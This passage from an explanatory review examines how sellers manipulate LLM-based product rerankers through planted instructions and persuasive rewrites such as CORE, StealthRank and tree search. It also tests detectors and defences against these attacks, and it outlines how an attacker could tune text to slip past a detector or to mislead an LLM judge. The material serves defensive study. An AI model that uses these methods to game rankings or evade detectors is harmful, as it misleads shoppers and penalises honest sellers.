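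In a shop, for example, the seller of the loud grinder might see the quiet one ranked first and copy its headings and phrases. If the other sellers did the same, the descriptions would become more alike, and customers would learn less from them about how the products differ.

Other models in this field assume that publishers know more than most sellers do. *The Search for Stability* (2023) assumes they know exactly what users need, and justifies this for niche subjects where a few specialists compete. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) assumes they know the ranking function and excludes the case where they don't. A listwise LLM ranker complicates this further because one seller's text can change how the model evaluates everyone else's.

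### When sellers would hold back

Competitors meet repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation could keep them honest. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two identical sellers of interchangeable products who compete in an endless series of rounds and can see whether the other attacked. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A lone successful attacker gets the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its size. As shares of the full market, the payoffs are:

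- Both hold back: ½ each
- One attacks: ½ + *p*/2 − *c* for the attacker and (1 − *p*)/2 for the other
- Both attack: ½ − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c* each

The grinder table uses these formulas with *p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.05 and β = 0.5.

Suppose each seller holds back until the other attacks, then attacks forever. Breaking the peace gains 35 sales in the first week and loses 21 in every week after that. Whether this is worthwhile depends on δ, the value of a sale next week relative to one this week. Both sellers hold back if

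δ ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − β)*p*²)

which is 0.7/1.12, or 0.625, for the grinders. If the victim retaliates only once and then forgives, the condition is δ ≥ 1 − 2*c*/*p*, or 0.875.

Either threshold looks easy to meet, since a business that expects to survive the year values next week's sales almost as much as this week's. But the prediction of restraint depends heavily on the assumption that sellers can see each other's attacks. Hu acknowledges that real sellers mostly see rankings, citations and traffic, which would make restraint harder. A persuasive rewrite looks like ordinary advertising, so a rival could take a year to notice it and retaliate. A marketplace seller who can close one account and open another also has less to fear from retaliation.

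More sellers also make restraint harder. With ten grinder sellers, each makes 10 sales a week if all hold back, and one that attacks alone makes 77, so δ has to be at least 0.92. This threshold comes from a corrected version of Hu's formula for mutual attack. The original omits each attacker's chance of being among the successful ones, so the expected shares can add up to more than the whole market. Using the uncorrected formula, Hu concludes that restraint becomes easier once there are many attackers, because they have to share the gains.

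### How detection and penalties change the decision

An engine can make attacks succeed less often or make them more expensive. The table shows how each change affects the value of δ that the two grinder sellers need to refrain from attacking.

| Success rate | Cost of an attack, in sales | Lowest δ for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 0.625 |
| 60% | 5 | 0.641 |
| 40% | 5 | 0.625 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.455 |
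| 80% | 15 | 0.446 |
| 80% | 40 | 0 |

Halving the success rate from 80% to 40% doesn't change the sellers' decision. It halves the extra sales an attacker can expect, but it also greatly reduces the loss sellers fear from a war, because both attacks now succeed in 16% of weeks instead of 64%. Hu therefore warns that a partial defence may not discourage attacks. A partial defence would still help customers, since fewer attacks would work.

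Hu also finds "futile defense regions", where capping the success rate changes nothing because attackers would choose a weaker attack anyway. With δ at 0.6 and the other grinder numbers unchanged, an attacker profits most at a 67% success rate, so a cap of 80% has no effect. This result assumes that the rival's retaliation weakens by the same amount as the attack. If the rival's strength were fixed, a stronger attack at the same cost would always earn more, and any cap would reduce the attacker's profit.

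Raising the cost of an attack works more reliably. If an engine catches one attack in ten and imposes a penalty worth 100 sales, the expected cost rises from 5 to 15 sales and the threshold falls to 0.446. At an expected cost of 40 sales, attacking is no longer profitable even for a seller who cares only about this week. Hu recommends penalizing attacks whether or not they succeed. Google's spam policy already allows the company to demote offenders, but a penalty deters sellers only if they expect to be caught.

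Without penalties, manipulating a reranker probably costs very little. Hu estimates the cost from the $15 to $450 that Pfrommer and colleagues spent with different model providers, and compares it with a profit of $1,000 to $100,000 per round. But the $15 to $450 paid for whole sets of experiments, and a single tree search cost less than $3.

Hu's estimates of the success rate, on the other hand, are probably too high. They include the average ranks that Tang and colleagues reported for StealthRank, but Nimase and colleagues could not reproduce most of them when they rescored its strings. Hu also treats a rise in rank as a chance of winning the whole market, although an engine that recommends three products would still leave sales for the other two.

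### What happens to users, sellers and the engine

Widespread attacks could damage search results much more than a single attack. In Yin and colleagues' tests, planting instructions in every irrelevant document cut nDCG@10 by more than half on average. Many sellers acting separately could come close to creating those conditions. But sellers of relevant products would probably plant instructions as well, which might restore some of the original ranking.

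The sellers' spending would largely cancel out, but some sellers would fare better than others because they can test their text against the engine or a good copy of it, while the rest have to guess. Suppose one grinder seller's attacks succeed 80% of the time and the other's 40%, with everything else as before. If both attack, Hu's formulas give the stronger seller 57 sales a week and the weaker one 17. The stronger seller would get only 50 if neither attacked, so it has no reason to hold back, however patient it is. Hu therefore suggests that platforms concentrate on the sellers with the most to gain from attacking.

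If every description makes an equally strong case, the descriptions no longer help an engine choose. It would then have to give more weight to evidence that sellers can't write themselves, such as sales figures, links from other sites or independent reviews. This is an inference, because neither Hu's model nor the experiments with several publishers include such signals. Sellers can also buy links and invent reviews, although that usually takes more effort than editing their own page. An engine that relied heavily on past sales would make it harder for a new product to get noticed, even if it was better.

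### Would optimization help small sellers?

Jin and colleagues present CORE partly as a remedy for an existing unfairness. They claim that models mostly follow the search engine's order. If so, small businesses and independent creators stay near the bottom, where customers never see them. A persuasive text could give these sellers a chance to be seen.

But the experiments promoted only one product at a time, and the last-placed products could belong to large brands. The paper's formula for position bias can be used to estimate what would happen if every seller planted text. It starts with the quality of a product's text and subtracts a penalty for each place down the list. With ten equally good texts and the paper's example penalty of 0.3, the product listed first has a 27% chance of being recommended first, and the last has a 1.8% chance. If only the last seller plants text, its chance might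 rise to 80%. If all ten plant equally effective text, every score rises by the same amount and the last seller's chance returns to 1.8%.

However, when Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the lowest-ranked pages gained visibility and the top ones lost it. This suggests that widespread adoption can weaken the advantage of a high position, at least when visibility is measured as a page's share of an answer. Small sellers could also gain if their listings leave out true and useful facts that larger competitors include.

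That is an argument for helping small sellers write complete descriptions. It is a weaker argument for CORE's method, which needs repeated access to the ranker and promotes a product whether or not it is the best choice. A large company can afford to run the method on its whole catalogue and rerun it whenever the model changes.

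## Tests of defences

An engine can only penalize planted text that it can detect. In tests, detectors have caught most texts from the attacks they were designed for, including fluent ones, but have missed many edits that merely sound confident. When few sellers manipulate their listings, even a small false-positive rate means that most accusations are false. Researchers have rarely tested a detector against an attacker who knows about it.

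### Perplexity filters and keyword lists

Perplexity filters mainly catch gradient-optimized strings. Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each edited description by that of the original. The ratio was 9.0 for Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings, 4.3 for StealthRank and 1.6 for RAF, but only 0.77 for tree search and 0.43 for content improvement. The last two methods made descriptions more predictable than the originals, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject many honest listings.

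The right threshold also depends on the catalogue. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) split each text into windows of ten tokens and used the highest perplexity of any window, so that a long ordinary description couldn't hide a short garbled string. They chose a threshold of 20,000 using Amazon listings and web passages. On a different set of products, that threshold caught only 22% of 1,776 StealthRank texts and wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary descriptions. A threshold of about 8,800 would have flagged 1% of those descriptions and caught between 23% and 63% of the StealthRank texts, depending on which model produced them.

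Nimase and colleagues used a keyword filter that looks for promotional language, with a list of 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". It flagged 74% of content-improvement rewrites but only 19% of descriptions with added statistics. It also flagged 6% of unedited descriptions on average, and 20% of the unedited items from C-SEO Bench, which include news and debate articles. The list contains common words such as "first" and "must", so a filter that suits a shop may not suit a general search engine.

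### An LLM judge and the gain it leaves

A language model can screen for intent instead of particular words. Nimase and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and used the probability the model gave to "yes" as the score.

Researchers often summarize a detector like this by its AUROC, the probability that a random edited description scores higher than a random original. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. The judge's AUROC for content improvement was 0.91. This figure can overstate how well the judge would work as a defence, because it summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half the catalogue, while a shop has to choose one. AUROC also gives edits that didn't raise a product's rank the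 same weight as edits that moved it to first place.

Residual gain avoids both problems. The team set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of the originals, the same share as the keyword list. They then restored the original text wherever the judge had flagged an edit, so that those products gained nothing, and recalculated the average gain. If ten sellers rewrite their listings, and five gain two places each while the other five gain none, the average gain is one place. A judge that flags three of the listings that gained nothing catches 30% of the edits but leaves the average gain unchanged.

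The table shows normalized rank gains on Llama-3.1-8B. In the last column, a listing loses its edit if either filter flags it. Together, the filters flag 10% of the original listings.

| Method | AUROC | Flagged by judge | Gain, no filter | Gain after judge | After keyword list | After either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Statistics | 0.96 | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
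| Content improvement | 0.91 | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| LLM guidance | 0.83 | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.72 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Tree search, Llama writer | 0.95 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen writer | 0.88 | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| StealthRank | 1.00 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

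The judge flagged 31% of content-improvement rewrites but removed only 14% of their gain, because most of the rewrites it flagged hadn't raised the product's rank. The keyword list removed nearly all of the gain from these rewrites but did little against added statistics. Using both filters helped, but tree search with the Qwen writer still kept almost half its gain.

The two versions of tree search were equally effective, but the judge flagged far fewer of the texts written by Qwen. The judge was the same Qwen model, which may explain the difference, but the team couldn't check this because they used only one judge.

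Thresholds also transferred badly between collections in this test. When the team set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of originals on four of the collections, the judge flagged 43% of originals on the fifth (13 of 30 fictitious products).

These false-positive rates cover only unedited descriptions. A seller who adds a real customer quotation makes the same kind of edit as one who invents a quotation, and the judge flagged three quarters of the added quotations. The false-positive rate for honest sellers who improve their listings could therefore be much higher than 6%.

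### Guards trained to recognise attacks

Developers can also download ready-made guards, which are models that classify text as safe or unsafe. In their pipeline study, Yin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and the much smaller Prompt Guard 2 on equal numbers of attacked and clean product descriptions. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks caught):

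F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prompt Guard detected planted instructions with an F1 of 95.6% and Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings with an F1 of 80.6%, but it scored at most 0.5% on tree search and both styles of CORE. On CORE, Llama Guard scored 11% and Qwen3Guard scored 1%. All three guards therefore missed almost all of the texts that were most likely to earn a recommendation in the full pipeline.

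The team then fine-tuned Prompt Guard on attacked and clean descriptions from 104 queries. On other queries, its average F1 over the seven attacks was 96.9%, and it scored at least 98% on both CORE styles. When only about one document in ten carried an attack, the average F1 was 81.2%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that current attacks are easy to detect. This is true of new texts from these seven attacks, but the result is weaker evidence about other attacks, because all seven appeared in both the training and the test data. Each CORE prompt contains one worked example with a distinctive series of headings. The guard may have learned to recognise that layout, and a seller could ask for a different one. Leaving one attack out of training and then testing the guard on it would show how well it detects attacks it has not seen.

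### Few attacks, many false alarms

F1 fell from 96.9% to 81.2% mostly because there were more clean documents. The guard's results on balanced data imply that it caught about 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 2.8% of clean descriptions. The table applies those rates to a shop with 100,000 listings.

| Share of listings attacked | Attacks caught | Honest listings flagged | Share of flags that are false |
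|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 48,500 | 1,400 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,700 | 2,520 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 970 | 2,772 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 2,797 | 97% |

The guard is equally accurate in every row, but the number of legitimate listings it could wrongly flag changes. If one listing in a thousand is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct.

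In the test with one attack in ten, an average of about 29% of the flags were false, compared with 21% in the table. This implies a false-positive rate of about 4%, so the guard was also somewhat less accurate on full lists of candidates.

Nobody knows how common persuasive manipulation is, but Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on only about eight web pages in a million. At that frequency, a guard with a 2.8% false-positive rate would flag about 28,000 innocent pages for every eight it caught. The original Prompt Guard would do better against planted instructions. It flagged no clean descriptions in either of Yin and colleagues' tests and caught roughly nine in ten planted instructions.

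The harm from wrongly flagging a listing depends on what the shop does with the flag. Sending 2,797 honest listings to a human reviewer is expensive, but automatically moving them to the bottom of the results could cost their sellers a large part of their income.

### Scoring how a text persuades

The main detector in SCI-Defense looks for persuasive techniques. For each candidate, GPT-4o-mini gives a score from 0 to 1 for appeals to authority, social proof (such as a claim that everyone is buying the product), urgency, attacks on competitors, and a narrative that leads to choosing the product. Its instructions contrast ordinary and manipulative uses of these techniques, so one plain safety certificate should score low and many endorsements should score high. It doesn't assess whether the claims are true.

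The final score is the larger of two numbers. The first is a weighted average of the five scores. The second applies only if the highest of the five is at least 0.65:

0.5 + 0.6 × (highest score − 0.65)

The system moves any listing with a final score of 0.55 or more to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason. Suppose the text for the loud coffee grinder scores 0.8 for disparaging the quiet one and 0 for the other four techniques. Its weighted average is 0.16, but the second number is 0.59, so the system demotes the listing. A listing whose text scores 0.5 on all five techniques has a final score of 0.5 and keeps its place.

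Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,152 texts in CORE's two styles, written for 480 Amazon queries and 96 web queries. It caught 90% of the reasoning texts and 96% of the reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It caught 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. Most of the misses were on web pages, where it caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews. Arguments for an informational page contained fewer criticisms of competitors and read less like a sales pitch.

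A much simpler rule based on length did almost as well. Listings edited by CORE had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts. Flagging everything over 3,437 characters caught 87% of the reasoning texts and 80% of the reviews, with 1.1% false positives. But the persuasion scores still separated attacked from honest texts of similar length, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98, so they measure more than length.

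GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, so the judge may have recognised its own model's style more easily. Using GPT-4o as the judge changed only about 1% of decisions on a sample of 720 texts. Rewording the judge's instructions had a larger effect. On a smaller sample, only 72% of texts received the same decision in all five scorings. Three of the four researchers also worked on CORE, and they report that TopCited.ai, one of their listed affiliations, already uses the system.

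The system did much worse on the older rewriting styles. The next table compares the system with the judge in the benchmark by Nimase and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits in both studies.

| Edit | Flagged by Nimase and colleagues' judge | Flagged by SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 76% | 70% |
| Citations | 63% | 13% |
| Statistics | 74% | 3% |
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 2% |

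Part of the gap comes from the thresholds, since SCI-Defense has a much lower false-positive rate. Its AUROC for citations was 0.95, so it usually scored them higher than honest text, but not high enough to flag them. The judges also test for different things. An invented statistic barely raises the persuasion score because it uses none of the five techniques forcefully. The persuasion judge flagged none of the StealthRank texts, while the benchmark's judge, which tests for any attempt to influence a ranking, flagged all of them.

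SCI-Defense showed the same limits against short additions. It detected all 120 texts that cited multiple endorsements and all 120 that made false claims of popularity, but only one of 120 that listed many possible users and settings for the product. Those lists improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries.

### Rewriting or comparing all the candidates

A shop can weaken planted text without identifying it by having a model paraphrase every description in neutral language or by cutting each one to 500 characters. Yu and colleagues compared these two methods with SCI-Defense on 240 CORE texts, 105 of which had put their product in the top three. Paraphrasing stopped 98 of the 105, while truncation and SCI-Defense each stopped 104.

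The side effects differed more. Paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of all honest listings out of the top three and truncation 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. Some of those listings may have deserved to fall, if their own sales talk had raised their rank. But truncation can remove a fact the customer needs, and neither method identifies which seller the shop should penalize.

Paraphrasing or truncating every description worked better than SCI-Defense against edits it couldn't recognise. Of 51 rewrites that reached the top three by adding quotations, citations, statistics, authoritative wording or keywords, paraphrasing stopped 35, truncation 30 and SCI-Defense 10.

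Another approach checks whether one candidate stands out from the rest. An early version of SCI-Defense combined the persuasion score with a measure of similarity between candidates. This version caught 348 of the 467 successful attacks, compared with 449 without the similarity measure. Most planted texts weren't unusually similar to their rivals, so a normal similarity score pulled their combined score below the threshold. The team removed the measure after seeing test results, but reports that the simpler version had also done better on the separate queries used to set thresholds.

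The current version still compares candidates in a limited way. It checks for an unusual density of query terms, specifications and use cases, unusual closeness to the query, and claims that contradict the product's recorded star rating. These checks caught almost none of CORE's texts, but they raised the detection rate for keyword-stuffed additions from 8% to 25%.

### Attackers who know the defence

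Attackers have already adapted to the simplest filters. StealthRank and RAF are designed to keep their text readable, but their strings still had higher perplexity than the originals. The writing model in tree search was instructed to avoid promotional words, but 44% of its texts contained at least one.

Yu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about a length limit by shortening CORE's additions until the whole listing was no longer than an honest one. This made the length rule useless but also weakened the attack. The shortened texts reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of trials, compared with 51% for the full versions and about 7% for Amazon listings without an attack. SCI-Defense barely reduced the rate, to between 15% and 19%, because most of the remaining arguments were too mild to flag. A threshold that flagged texts more readily, including 2.5% of honest ones, cut the success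 rate of one shortened version from 17.5% to 5.4%.

Bagga and colleagues came closest to testing an adaptive attack on a judge. They had GPT-4.1 revise dishonest prompts to avoid being flagged, and GPT-5 failed to flag more than 90% of the rewrites produced by one of these prompts.

No attacker optimized text against the benchmark's judge, the fine-tuned guard or the whole of SCI-Defense. A seller could do so with existing tree-search methods by giving a score of zero to any draft that the detector flags. The search would then favour drafts that both rank well and avoid detection. The seller would need access to the detector or a similar one, but some detectors, such as Prompt Guard, have public weights. An LLM judge also reads the listing, so a seller could plant text to mislead it directly, as Tamber and Lin did with relevance judges. Nimase and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks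 have repeatedly broken detectors in other fields.

### Training a reranker against rewritten pages

A defence can also change how the reranker scores documents. In September 2026, Li and colleagues presented GEO Defender, which trains a reranker to score original pages above versions rewritten for answer engines. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of the attack.

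They start with a small pointwise reranker, keep its weights fixed and train a small set of additional weights. Each training example pairs an original page with its rewritten version:

loss = −log σ(β × [change in original's score − change in rewrite's score])

The changes are relative to the untrained reranker. β sets how strong the preference is, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the untrained reranker gives an original page a score of 2 and its rewrite a score of 3. If training moves them to 2.3 and 1, the changes are +0.3 and −2. With β set to 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. Other examples require a different relevant page to beat the rewrite, and another part of the loss penalises changes to the order of unedited pages.

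The second part of GEO Defender is a set of guidelines in the generator's prompt that describe signs of manipulation and reasons to trust a source. A language model compares successful and failed defences and revises the guidelines.

Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples of three rewriting methods and tested it on 616 examples of seven methods. Each test list had ten web pages, one of them rewritten, and the reranker passed five to the generator. The table gives averages over five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. "Other pages used" shows how much the answer uses the unedited pages, relative to an answer generated from the original list, so 100% means no loss.

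| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Other pages used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

With GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut the use of rewritten pages from 45% to 10%, and the guidelines alone did about the same. The reranker had less effect on the other pages. The generator still used 99% as much of them, compared with 78% with the guidelines alone. GEO Defender also worked on the four rewriting methods it hadn't been trained on, though less consistently on two of them. This is a harder test than the one used for the fine-tuned guard, but the main experiments don't include an attacker who knew about the defence.

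The 50% starting rate is hard to interpret. Five of the ten pages reach the generator, so an average page reaches it half the time without any rewriting. The main comparison doesn't show how often the answers used the same pages before the rewrite, so the attack may have gained much less than 50 percentage points. If so, GEO Defender leaves a rewritten page much worse off than if its owner had never changed it.

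GEO Defender would deter manipulation, but it could also demote honestly edited pages. Li and colleagues treat the rewritten pages as factually faithful to the originals and say that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not in mechanism, but their reranker can't detect intent. Unedited pages did well under GEO Defender, but a publisher who had clarified a page and added a genuine source might lose rank along with the attackers. The main results don't measure how often this would happen.

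### Other changes to the ranker

The easiest way to separate instructions from data is to warn the model in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested a fixed warning, which had little effect on most models. With GPT-5.5, it reduced the use of rewritten pages from 45% to 36% but also cut the use of the other pages from 90% to 72%, so it had partly made the model less likely to use any page. Sun and colleagues tested a prompt that forbade models to follow requests in documents, and found that it didn't reliably stop explicit commands either.

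A developer could instead train the ranker not to follow commands in documents. None of these four studies tests a ranker trained that way. Even if the training worked perfectly, it would not stop CORE's texts, since they contain no commands.

Shuffling the candidates and combining the results would weaken texts that work only in particular orders. Nimase and colleagues take the median rank over ten shuffled lists to make their measurements fairer, and a shop could do the same with its live results by running the reranker ten times as often. They didn't compare this with using a single order, so they haven't measured how much protection it gives. But they measured all their reported gains after taking the median, so shuffling didn't eliminate them. An attacker can also shuffle the list while refining the text, as tree search already does.

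A pointwise reranker would keep one seller's text from affecting other sellers' scores, but it has other weaknesses. Requiring it to agree with an LLM ranker might stop sellers from gaining by adding quotations, which lowered products' ranks on the benchmark's cross-encoder. This requirement would do less against tree search or content improvement, which worked on both kinds of ranker. Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, resisted planted instructions, but the tests used fixed instructions that nobody had refined against it.

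Finally, a ranker could use evidence that sellers can't easily write themselves. Yin and colleagues suggest that ratings, reviews, brand reputation and past sales might make attacks less effective, but they didn't include these in their pipeline. Adding them to the prompt may not be enough, since the Amazon listings in Jin and colleagues' experiments already included ratings and review counts, and CORE still moved most of its targets from last place to first.

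A shop could give evidence such as past sales a fixed weight outside the language model. Suppose half of a product's final score comes from the model and half from past sales, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The grinder-cleaning brush gets 0.2 from the model and 0.1 for sales, for a final score of 0.15. Even if planted text raised the model's score to 1, the brush would reach only 0.55, well below the 0.85 of a quiet grinder that gets 0.9 from the model and 0.8 for sales. The same rule would hold back a better grinder that hasn't sold any units yet, since its final score couldn't exceed 0.5.
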